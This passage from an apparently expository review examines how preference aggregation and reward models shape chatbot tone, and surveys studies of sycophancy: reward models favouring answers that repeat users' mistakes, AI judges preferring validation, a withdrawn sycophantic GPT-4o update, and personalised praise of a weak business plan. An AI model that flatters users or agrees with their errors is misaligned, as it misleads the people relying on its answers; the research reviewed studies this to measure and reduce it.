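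Applied to tone, the same rule can produce blandness. Suppose a reward model predicts a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 2 for a warm answer, and a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.3 for a neutral one. The warm answer is better on average. But the tenth percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, which gives

warm: 0.2 − 1.28 × 2 = −2.36

neutral: 0 − 1.28 × 0.3 = −0.38.

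The neutral answer now wins easily. The warm answer would need a mean of about 2.2 to overtake it. The neutral answer wins at every percentile below the 45th, so the result does not depend on choosing an extreme one.

If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.5, a chatbot trained on the means gives the warm answer 60% of the time, and one trained on the tenth percentiles gives it 2% of the time. The users who like warmth most don't affect the second figure. A tenth of users value the warm answer at 2.76 or more, but the tenth percentile would be the same if they valued it at 10, or only at 1.

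A percentile target also sets a sharp threshold for how large a minority must be to affect the result. In the population with ideal points of 0.2 and 0.8, the best tone at the tenth percentile is 0.5 if the warm camp makes up 12% of users. If it makes up 8%, the best tone is 0.2, and the camp has no effect.

Risk-averse training could also suppress unusual tones that nobody dislikes, if the reward model gave them wide spreads only because it was trained on few examples of them.

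### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training a chatbot for whichever group of users it serves worst. They first learn a separate reward model for each group by expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between sorting the data into groups and refitting each group's model. They then train one chatbot to maximise

lowest average score among the groups − β × (distance from the reference model).

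Their case against a single reward model rests partly on a theorem. They compare a chatbot trained on the averaged reward with one trained only for a particular group, and prove that the group loses at least an amount proportional to

ε × (1 − share of raters in the group),

where ε measures how distinctive the group's votes are. If there are two groups, this minimum is nine times as large for a group with 10% of the raters as for one with 90%. The theorem doesn't show that the loss is large in practice, since it gives only a lower limit. A chatbot trained for the worst-off group can also fall short of what each group would get from its own chatbot.

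Chakraborty and colleagues use an experiment with film reviews to illustrate the problem they want to solve. The majority wanted positive sentiment, the minority wanted concise text, and each group hardly cared about the other's preference. Training on a single reward produced text that was very positive but not concise. A short, positive review could have satisfied both groups, so serving the minority needn't have made the results much worse for the majority.

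When tastes are directly opposed, there may be no answer that suits both groups. Suppose one group likes warmth, the other dislikes it, and developers measure each group's score as a gain over the reference model. Any change in how often the chatbot is warm makes one group worse off, so the best policy, judged by the worse-off group's score, is to keep the reference model's tone. If warmth can vary by degrees and developers instead measure each group's loss from its ideal point, the same standard gives a compromise at a warmth of 0.5, however small one group is. If only 5% of users prefer warmth, the average loss at 0.5 is 0.09, compared with 0.017 at 0.23, the warmth that minimizes the average loss.

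These two outcomes differ because developers chose different zero points, and votes can't be used to determine which is right. Adding five points to every score from one group's reward model would not change its predictions, but it could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. Developers who want to protect the least satisfied users therefore have to decide how to compare satisfaction between groups.

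### Keeping several reward models

Another option is to train several reward models and preserve the disagreement between them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if the share of them that prefers each answer matches the share of raters who do. If three quarters of raters prefer the warm answer to the plain one, three out of four equally weighted reward models should score it higher. The error to minimise is the average over pairs of

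(share of reward models preferring A − share of raters preferring A)².

The set of reward models can be fairly small. If developers could copy all the preferences of k raters chosen at random, the expected error would be at most 1/(4k). With four raters, that is at most 0.0625, equivalent to missing the vote share by 25 percentage points. With 25 raters, the equivalent miss falls to 10 points. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to one divided by the error.

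However, developers don't have anyone's complete preferences, and the researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, unless a standard assumption in computer science is false. The researchers instead approximate one by training a reward model on the vote shares, training the next on the remaining error, and readjusting the weights after each addition. This method requires several votes on each pair but not the raters' identities.

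On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at about six models. The comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because it counts only which answer a single model ranks higher. It ignores the size of the gap in scores, which a Bradley–Terry model can use to express the strength of a preference, such as 75%.

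Even an uninformative set of reward models can beat the single-model limit. Two equally weighted models that always contradict each other predict a 50% split on every pair, and their error is below the limit whenever the average majority is smaller than 75%. The average majority was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so those results alone are weak evidence that the method learned who disagrees about what. The result for a dataset of Reddit summaries is more convincing because the average majority there was 84%, too large for predicting a 50% split on every pair to beat the limit.

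A set of reward models can also match the vote shares without matching the actual camps of raters. Suppose raters split evenly on both warmth and hedging. In one calibrated set, one reward model scores warm, hedged answers highest and another scores plain, confident answers highest. In a second set, one scores warm, confident answers highest and the other plain, hedged answers. Both sets fit the votes on each feature equally well, but only the second includes a reward model suited to a user who wants warm, confident answers.

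Halpern and colleagues would train a separate chatbot on each reward model, and they describe three ways to use them:

- The system can show users answers from all the chatbots or merge them into one.
- It can choose the chatbot that fits a user's stated preference.
- It can pick a chatbot at random, in proportion to the weights.

Merging the answers could bring back the middling tone, and picking at random gives many users a tone they dislike, as in the table at the start of this section. The researchers recommend random choice mainly for creative work, where variety is useful in itself. For tone, choosing by stated preference seems best.

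They also see a small set of reward models as a safeguard against extreme personalisation, and prove that developers can remove those that disagree too often with raters in general. But the guarantee is weak when raters are divided. If the best reward model disagrees with raters 30% of the time, the theorem allows one that disagrees more than 60% of the time, which is worse than chance.

### Learning each user's weights

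Developers can instead estimate how much each user values particular features. They start from the population's average coefficients and adjust them as the user votes. The more votes a user has cast, the further the estimates can move from the average.

Movva and colleagues tested this on the most divisive feature in Community Alignment, the use of prose instead of lists. They fitted a general model to the votes of raters who had contributed relatively little data. For each of the other raters, they used one to 16 conversations to estimate a personal coefficient on prose, then predicted that rater's remaining votes.

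The improvement was statistically significant but small, reaching 1.1 points of AUC with 16 conversations. AUC measures how well a model separates wins from losses, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. When there were few conversations to learn from, choosing those whose answers differed most in format gave larger gains than choosing at random. A personal coefficient on empathy would probably help less, since raters varied far less over empathy than over prose.

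A rough calculation shows why tone is harder to learn than formatting. Suppose users' coefficients on a feature have a spread of s, and one user compares pairs of answers that differ only in whether they have that feature. Developers need at least about 4/s² of these comparisons to halve the variance of their estimate of that user's coefficient. The table applies this formula to the spreads and frequencies that *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* reports for Arena. The last column assumes that the features of the two answers in a pair are independent.

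| Feature | Spread | Comparisons that isolate the feature | Ordinary votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 0.99 | 4 | 21 |
| Assertive hedging | 0.41 | 24 | 48 |
| Tentative hedging | 0.30 | 44 | 150 |
| Positive tone | 0.05 | 1,600 | 4,700 |

The figure for positive tone is very uncertain because it depends on a very uncertain estimate of the spread. If the spread were 0.30, positive tone would take 44 comparisons, the same as tentative hedging. Even so, a weak taste is hard to detect in noisy choices, and it matters less if developers get a weak taste wrong.

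Learning a person's tastes takes even longer when those tastes change with the request. If half the variance in tastes for assertive hedging came from changes between one person's requests, the spread of lasting differences between people would be 0.29, and developers would need 48 comparisons instead of 24. Shayegani and colleagues found that people want more empathy for some tasks than for others, so developers should first fit the tone to the request and then adjust it with a personal coefficient.

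### Simulated gains from routing and steering

Fradkin and colleagues used their choice model of Arena votes to estimate how much a platform could gain from knowing its users' tastes. They collected answers from ten chatbots to 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users, whose tastes they drew from the estimated distributions. They compared several ways of choosing an answer against a baseline of always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the chatbot with the highest average value.

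A router given only the prompt and the ten answers won 54% of the time. One also given the user's tastes won 65%. In a separate simulation, the platform had to infer 200 users' tastes from their choices. After ten comparisons, it had closed 29% of the gap between the two routers' win rates. After 40, it had closed 58% of the gap and won 60% of the time.

Most of this learning was probably about features other than tone, since users differed most over links, emoji and tables. When the researchers estimated users' tastes from 40 choices between randomly paired chatbots, the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the true tastes across all the coefficients.

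The routers also had to generate ten answers for every one they delivered. With 40 past choices to learn from, a system that used less compute by choosing a chatbot before seeing any answers won 53% of the time, or 54% if it also used the prompt. Much of the 65% win rate therefore depended on seeing the finished answers.

Stating the user's tastes in the prompt worked about as well as routing. The researchers turned the strongest tastes of 100 simulated users into up to four instructions each, such as a request for short answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro with these instructions won 68% of the time, against 65% for the user-aware router on the same users and prompts. Choosing among answers from six chatbots, with and without the instructions, raised the figure to 77%. The instructions helped only the intended user, and another user would have found the resulting answers very slightly worse than ordinary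 ones.

We can learn little about tone from these results. Links, emoji, tables and length accounted for nearly all the gain from steering, with links alone contributing 42%. An instruction about a feature was also possible only if the user's coefficient for it differed from the average by more than 0.35. Under the fitted distributions, about 39% of users differ that much on assertive hedging and 24% on tentative hedging, but practically nobody does on positive tone.

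Fradkin and colleagues collected no new human votes. The choice model that determined the instructions also scored the answers, so any mistake in it about what users like could make the steering look better than it was. For example, it scores a broken link the same as a working one. Real users might also find that answers follow their instructions too literally. Having people vote on steered and ordinary answers would test both possibilities.

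### When a personal taste is for flattery

Personal tuning can give people more of what they vote for even when it is bad for them. Suppose half of users have a coefficient of 1.5 for praise, half have −1.5, and the reference model praises the user in 20% of its answers. Training on a single score for all users would leave this share unchanged because the votes cancel. If developers instead trained on each user's own score with β at 0.5, users who like praise would get it in 83% of their answers, and those who dislike it would get it in 1%. Overall, praise would more than double. Users who dislike praise would benefit, but those who like it might be told that a weak business plan was excellent.

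The same problem affects accuracy. In the choice model of Arena votes, an estimated 16% of users give no weight to accuracy as scored by an AI judge. In another version of the model that fits equally well, 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. The AI judge's errors may explain part of this, and some voters may not have noticed mistakes. A router that took these preferences at face value would still ignore accuracy when choosing answers for such users. The user-aware router also selected chatbots with lower benchmark scores, averaging 63 on an index where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.

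Movva and colleagues recommend personalising only low-risk features, such as formatting, and leaving out political and other value-laden ones. They worry about creating echo chambers and point out that developers can't easily exclude features from a system that learns a user's tastes as a whole. Developers can do this easily when each feature has its own weight. For example, they could let a user's votes change how often the chatbot expresses sympathy but keep the weights on accuracy and praise the same for everyone.

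The boundary is harder to draw for hedging, because removing "probably" from an uncertain diagnosis changes the information as well as the tone. Neither study tested whether personal tuning makes chatbots more flattering or less accurate, so the size of the risk is unknown.

### Asking users what they want

A system that learns each user's taste from votes has to start new users at the average taste, because they haven't voted yet. Asking users which tone they prefer is quicker, and commercial chatbots already have tone settings. Users can also change a stated preference for a single request without waiting for the system to adapt.

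For this to affect training, reward models have to follow stated preferences. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. The researchers created 288 artificial users by combining 18 sets of values from World Values Survey respondents with 16 combinations of style preferences. Each user preferred one of two options for each of four features: warmth, confidence, length and reading difficulty. GPT-4o wrote answers that took different positions on a question, then rewrote them in contrasting styles. Six reward models and AI judges had to pick the answer that fitted the user.

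Models were more than 99% accurate when the prompt contained only the relevant preferences. When it contained the user's full profile, with about 200 statements of values and four of style, even the best models got no more than about 75% right. The 99% figure is partly due to the design, because the researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given the relevant preferences. But this filtering also means that the answers contained enough information, and that the models struggled to find or apply the right part of the profile.

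Accuracy was about three percentage points lower for warmth than for the other styles, while accuracy for confidence was similar to that for length and reading difficulty. The models' default biases may have contributed to the errors. Without a profile, most models favoured confident answers, and several favoured cold, formal answers over warm ones.

Stated style preferences can also lead models to neglect substance. Some tests paired an answer that matched the user's values with one that matched their preferred style. With no instruction about which mattered more, all six models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. A user who asks for warmth could therefore get a warm answer that suits them less well in other ways. Developers can reduce this risk by telling the model which preferences take priority, which improved accuracy in these tests.

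The test made tone easy to recognise. The instructions required the warm version to be "extremely warm, positive, and caring" and the confident version to contain no hedging. Ghate and colleagues describe their controlled setting as an upper bound on performance, since ordinary answers differ more subtly. However, the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at finding the relevant part of a long profile.

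Many users will never state a preference, so developers still have to choose a default. The best default depends on how readily people change it. In the population where 70% prefer a warmth of 0.2 and 30% prefer 0.8, the best fixed tone is 0.38, with an average loss of 0.076. A default of 0.2 has a higher loss, 0.108, if nobody changes it. But it fully satisfies the users who prefer 0.2, and if more than 30% of the others switched to 0.8, the average loss would be lower than with a default of 0.38 that nobody changed.

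## Do reward models favour an ingratiating tone?

Reward models clearly favour confident wording, and they often score an answer higher because it repeats the user's mistake. The evidence that they favour praise or reassurance for its own sake is weaker. In one controlled test, they chose validating answers slightly less often than people did.

### Warmth, ingratiating tone and sycophancy

Suppose a user with flu writes, "I feel awful, but my leftover antibiotics should clear this up." A warm reply might be "I'm sorry you feel so rough. Antibiotics don't work on flu, though." An ingratiating reply might be "How sensible of you to act early, and what a smart thing to check! Antibiotics don't work on flu, though." Both replies correct the mistake. A third reply, "Yes, they should clear it up," contains no sympathy or praise, but it is sycophantic because it agrees with the user at the expense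 of accuracy.

Praise can also be sycophantic if it misleads, as when a chatbot calls a weak essay excellent. Researchers often use "sycophancy" for both an ingratiating tone and agreement with mistakes, so it matters what each study measured.

### Agreement in early preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They asked GPT-4 which answer in each pair showed more of 24 features, including truthfulness, friendliness, empathy, and agreement with beliefs that the user had stated or implied. They then predicted the raters' choices with

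P(A wins) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₄φ₂₄),

where φ is +1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if neither does, and α is the feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in data it hadn't seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, although authoritative wording sometimes had the strongest. Truthfulness also helped. The ranking is slightly biased towards agreement because the researchers reported stated and implied beliefs as one combined effect. For example, two features that each raised an answer's chance from 50% to 53% would together raise it to 56%.

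The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time, but the corrections gave no explanation, so it may have been rewarding detail. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but the sycophantic answer still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Those answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each misconception.

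Optimising for these scores had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users liked and to repeat their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been its only source.

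### Flattering answers in controlled pairs

It is hard to tell from votes on ordinary answers whether people were responding to flattery or to something else in the answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature at a time. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that it had rewritten both versions in each pair. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

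The table shows how often each side preferred the version with more of the feature.

| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | About the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Extra length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Broad, vague claims | Well below the models | About 61% |
| Agreement and validation | About 50% | Slightly below people |

The last feature is the closest to an ingratiating tone. The researchers called it sycophancy, but they instructed GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without overdoing it. The published example, a response to a question about the benefits of exercise, begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and calls the question insightful. The test prompts instead contained opinions, such as that modern art is lazy.

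Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of these pairs, but the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement averaged 74.1%, counting a unanimous panel as 100% and a two-to-one panel as 67%, after the researchers left out pairs with no clear winner. Three people choosing between two answers by coin flip would average 75%. The majority on a given pair is therefore largely a matter of chance, whether the raters had no preference or opposite ones, and even a perfect reward model would often disagree with it.

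Training against flattery didn't help here. After fine-tuning on pairs in which the losing answer had extra validation, the reward models chose validating answers 7.9 points less often, and their disagreement with people rose to 44.4%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in disagreement makes sense because the models had already chosen validating answers slightly less often than people did.

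By contrast, the AI judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the validating version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for people. Developers who replace a reward model with an AI judge could therefore make a chatbot more ingratiating, although newer judges may not share this bias.

### Agreement with mistakes and dislike of hedging

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers to measure sycophancy in the strict sense. They kept only questions for which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. An ideal reward model would follow every correct suggestion and no incorrect ones.

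| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 63% | 60% |
| Llama 8B (Allen Institute for AI) | 58% | 99.6% |
| Qwen 0.6B (Skywork) | 43% | 84% |
| Llama 8B (Skywork) | 31% | 89% |
| Qwen 8B (Skywork) | 24% | 96% |

The older DeBERTa model followed correct suggestions no more often than wrong ones, although it had answered all these questions correctly without help. The extra sentence may have disrupted its scoring rather than shifted it towards the user's view. The other four models clearly responded to the suggestion. The two models built on Llama 8B differed widely, so data and training methods seem to matter as well as the base model.

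The researchers also compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". All five reward models preferred the direct version even when the answer was wrong. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Arena voters were nearly indifferent to tentative wording on average, though individuals seemed to differ. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the reward models were tested on quiz questions, where people have less reason to welcome hedging than in everyday requests.

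Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' bias against hedging without retraining them. They measured the average difference between the models' internal activations for hedged and direct answers, then removed that component before the models computed a score. Afterwards, the models tended to favour the direct wording on questions they could answer and the hedged wording on questions they couldn't. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The same method failed for sycophancy because it made the models less likely to follow right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

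On school mathematics questions, the DeBERTa model favoured wordy answers, while several newer models penalised them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A sympathetic sentence makes an answer longer, so one reward model might raise the answer's score and another might lower it because of the length rather than the sympathy.

### Positive wording

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used a language model to change the tone of answers that people had already judged, while keeping their meaning. They rewrote a random 1% of HH-RLHF, about 1,600 pairs. A reward model's choices agreed with the original human votes 74% of the time on the original dataset and 71% of the time on the rewritten pairs.

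Of the five features the researchers tracked, only positivity had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new mismatch rose by 13% if the answer people preferred became less positive, and by 12% if the rejected answer became more positive. (The paper's text attributes the 12% result to preferred answers, but its formula refers to rejected ones.) These effects are small. If 10% of pairs would have become mismatches anyway, a 13% increase in the odds would raise that to 11.2%.

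Nobody voted on the rewritten answers, so the study assumes that people's choices would have stayed the same. Some raters might have changed their minds when a rejected answer became more cheerful, and in those cases the reward model's scores would have matched human preferences. The experiment also tested only one reward model, a small DeBERTa model with 435 million parameters. The results show that this model was sensitive to positivity, but not that it favoured positive wording more than people do.

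### Biases of raters and biases of models

A reward model can favour praise because raters do, or because it estimates their preferences wrongly from their votes. Suppose every rater has a coefficient of 0.5 for praise. Given two otherwise equal answers, they will choose the one with praise 62% of the time, and a reward model that fits their votes will score it 0.5 points higher. More votes of the same kind won't change this. Developers who think this shared preference is bad for users have to use another source of judgment, such as fact-checking or rules against empty praise.

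Now suppose raters don't care about praise, but answers with praise also tend to give better advice, which is worth 0.5 points. A reward model that can't separate the two may give praise the same 0.5 points. Here the bias exists only in the model, and developers can correct it with votes on pairs that differ only in praise. Raters agree with one another in both examples, so neither bias results from averaging opposed tastes.

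The controlled pairs suggest that people share some of the reward models' preferences but not others. The preference for lists is largely shared, but reward models favoured long answers and jargon much more often than people did. Validation fits neither pattern for reward models, though the three AI judges favoured it far more than people did.

The evidence on praise itself is less clear. Answers that complimented the question tended to win in the votes that Findeis and colleagues analysed, but raters may have preferred those answers for reasons other than the compliments.

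### The GPT-4o update and votes from users

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 as evidence that changing a chatbot's personality can have unintended effects in real products. The paper doesn't examine what caused the sycophancy, and an update can change many things at once.

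A thumbs-up button could encourage agreement more than paid raters' comparisons do. In their experiment on misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a false answer next to a correction, and the mistaken belief was somebody else's. A user who clicks thumbs-up usually sees one answer, addressed to them. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure flu has no obvious reason to mark down an answer that says they do.

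If developers add votes like these to an existing reward, the result depends on how much weight they get. Suppose the main reward model takes one point off a flattering answer, while a second model, trained on thumbs-up votes, adds two. If the second model has a weight of w, the combined effect is

(1 − w) × (−1) + w × 2 = 3w − 1.

Flattery gains once w exceeds one third. Developers could therefore keep a reward model that penalises flattery and still train a flattering chatbot.

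### Does warmth itself bring sycophancy?

If a warm manner makes chatbots agree with users' mistakes, a reward model that favours warmth would also produce sycophancy, even if it never rewarded agreement directly. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth has this effect. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies more warmly while preserving their content. They then fine-tuned five language models to imitate the warm replies.

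The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four tests of factual accuracy, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when they stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests.

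In the analysis that included mistaken beliefs, warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher even when the user expressed no belief or emotion. A wrong belief added only about four points to that gap, so most of the extra errors weren't sycophancy in the strict sense.

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported this comparison for two models. The results suggest something about the warm style caused the errors.

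Besides warmth, the rewriting instructions for the warm style called for an informal manner, reassurance, and the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend". The cold style was also more direct and concise. A model might have become less accurate because it learned to reassure people or talk casually, even if sympathy alone would not have reduced accuracy.

### The case against blaming warmth

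Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused most of these declines. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on the original ChatGPT replies and another on replies rewritten with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions. If warmth were the cause, the models trained on the original replies should have done clearly better.

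The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, compared with the same models before fine-tuning. The studies used different models and scoring methods, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

| Test | Warm replies (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Original replies (Shi and colleagues) | Warm replies (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −8.4 | −7.0 | −5.7 |
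| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −4.9 | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | −8.6 | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| MASK (pressure to spread disinformation) | −5.4 | −3.3 | +5.0 |

Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. The MASK averages combine one model that improved by more than 30 points with either kind of reply and two that got worse. Results on the other three tests were more consistent and support the claim that fine-tuning on these conversations can reduce accuracy without any change in tone.

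This doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because cold replies to the same kind of conversations did little harm in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Shi and colleagues used smaller models than those in the cold comparison, about ten times as many conversations and a higher learning rate, so their training may have disturbed the models more. Their two sets of replies also differed in more than tone. The original replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, and rewriting may have improved them in ways that hid harm from the warm tone. A third set of replies, rewritten by the same model in a neutral tone, would have been a cleaner control.

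The experiment also provides little evidence about sycophancy. In Shi and colleagues' test, models chose between opinions on philosophy, language research and politics after the user had stated a view. Before any fine-tuning, the three models sided with the user 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth could hardly have raised that rate. And most of these questions have no agreed answer, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues tested agreement with factual errors.

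Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the test questions. Models trained on warm replies from this dataset stayed within three points of their original scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. On MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, their scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. Models trained to use warmth only for emotional support, and a direct, firm or professional tone elsewhere, scored 7 to 29 points higher than the warm ones. The researchers' own results suggest that warmth in every answer can do harm, although the firm replies also gave the models practice in correcting users.

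The amount of warmth may matter too. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm, caring and supportive, its empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.67 to 4.18 out of 5, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA changed by less than one point. With the "closest and most supportive friend" instructions, its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and could have marked correct paraphrases wrong.

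Studies also disagree about how training for warmth affects responses to harmful requests. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused such requests about as often as the originals did. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that training for warmth makes models easier to manipulate into producing harmful output. They propose training on conversations in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies. These examples show a model being warm without giving in, which ordinary friendly conversations rarely do.

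All these experiments taught models to imitate warm replies or told them to be warm. Shi and colleagues also ran a small test with a reward, which is closer to how a reward model affects a chatbot. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to raise its scores from an AI judge, which graded answers mainly for empathy. The model's empathy on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points. It already sided with users' opinions 96% of the time, and that rate rose by only half a point. The researchers did only one training run and didn't train a comparison model on a reward without empathy, so the losses could have come from the empathy reward or from the extra training itself.

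## Is averaging the cause of a bland, pleasing style?

The claim that averaged preferences make chatbots bland and ingratiating rests on four premises:

1. Raters have opposed tastes for distinctive tones, such as humour or bluntness.
2. Those tastes cancel when a reward model turns the votes into one score.
3. Mild approval and reassurance please most raters a little and offend few.
4. Training amplifies whatever small shared preference remains.

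If all four hold, a chatbot should lose its distinctive tones and become more reassuring.

### Does averaging explain both halves?

Suppose a chatbot can be humorous, blunt or reassuring, but only one at a time, and the reference model uses each tone equally often. Half the raters value humour at 1 and bluntness at −1, the other half have the reverse tastes, and everyone values reassurance at 0.2. Reassuring answers then win 54% of their comparisons with either of the other tones, so the reward model scores them 0.16 points higher. With β at 0.1, the trained chatbot is reassuring 71% of the time, although reassurance is nobody's favourite. If developers instead trained a separate chatbot for each half of the raters, each chatbot would use its raters' favourite tone more than 99% of the time.

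The result changes if an answer of any tone can include a reassuring sentence. Suppose half the reference model's answers include one, everyone values it at 0.2, and raters compare answers that differ only in that sentence. Training then raises the share of answers that include it to 88%, whether developers pool the votes or train separate chatbots.

Averaging can therefore explain a lack of humour or bluntness, but it explains reassurance only where reassurance replaces another tone. An answer can't easily be both blunt and reassuring, but a reassuring answer can still include a joke.

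### Opposed tastes for distinctive tones

The best evidence that users have opposed tastes in tone is about hedging, on which Arena users seem widely split. The studies described earlier contain no estimates of individual tastes for humour or bluntness.

Such tastes could be distributed like the values measured in a survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in the five Community Alignment countries to choose between answers to everyday requests. Each person saw 20 prompts with four answers each. Two answers took opposite sides on a dimension such as secular or traditional values, one was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 1 on each dimension. The scores had a single peak near the balanced middle, but substantial numbers of people leaned clearly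 each way.

If tastes in tone have this shape, many people want a moderate tone from a chatbot, and it isn't an unwanted compromise. The scoring may overstate how many, though, because someone who picked answers at random would also average about 0.5.

### Do opposed tastes cancel?

Equal and opposite preferences cancel out under the Bradley–Terry formula. But the reward models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

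Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested six reward models on open-ended requests, which can have many different good answers. They collected 25 ratings of each of 750 answers and 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs. The models' scores tracked people's average ratings less closely for the answers that raters disagreed about most, and also for answers of similar average quality. The researchers conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally well. If opposed tastes simply cancelled out, two divisive answers with the same average rating should get about the same score.

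Part of this drop is probably a statistical effect. When people's ratings of an answer range from 1 to 5, the average is usually near 3, so the averages for disputed answers differ less from one another. If a reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with people's average ratings overall, halving the spread of those averages would cut the correlation to 0.28, even if the errors in the model's scores stayed the same size.

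*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a similar problem in hate speech detection and suggests that merging annotators' labels makes a classifier overconfident about disputed posts. It presents the same effect in reward models as an untested hypothesis. The study also had only three annotators per post, so it couldn't distinguish real disagreement from mistakes.

Raters' opposing tastes can cancel out only if the raters see distinctive answers. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers from the same model, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one emphasising economic or physical security 30% of the time. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. If developers rarely show raters a blunt or funny answer, the votes contain little information about those tones, and combining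 the votes differently won't help much.

The survey also included 21 chatbots, whose English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of participants matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both dimensions. If developers had trained the models on an average of these participants' choices, the models should have scored near the middle of the participants' range. Developers may have used very different raters, and values aren't the same as tone, but the result shows that chatbots can be similar without reflecting an average of people's preferences.

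### Does reassurance please nearly everyone a little?

A feature that pleases most people slightly and offends few would have a small positive mean and a small spread across users. The estimates for positive tone on Arena roughly fit this pattern, since they imply that about four in five users like it slightly and hardly anyone dislikes it much. But the estimate of the spread is so uncertain that nearly half of users could dislike a positive tone.

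Averages in other datasets give mixed support. Optimistic framing gained in Community Alignment, and Movva and colleagues found that Reddit comments gained 10 points when they offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance. But in Community Alignment, answers with practical steps gained 17 points over those with abstract advice about mindset. People may like encouragement, but not as a substitute for help. In the controlled pairs described earlier, people chose the more validating answer only about half the time.

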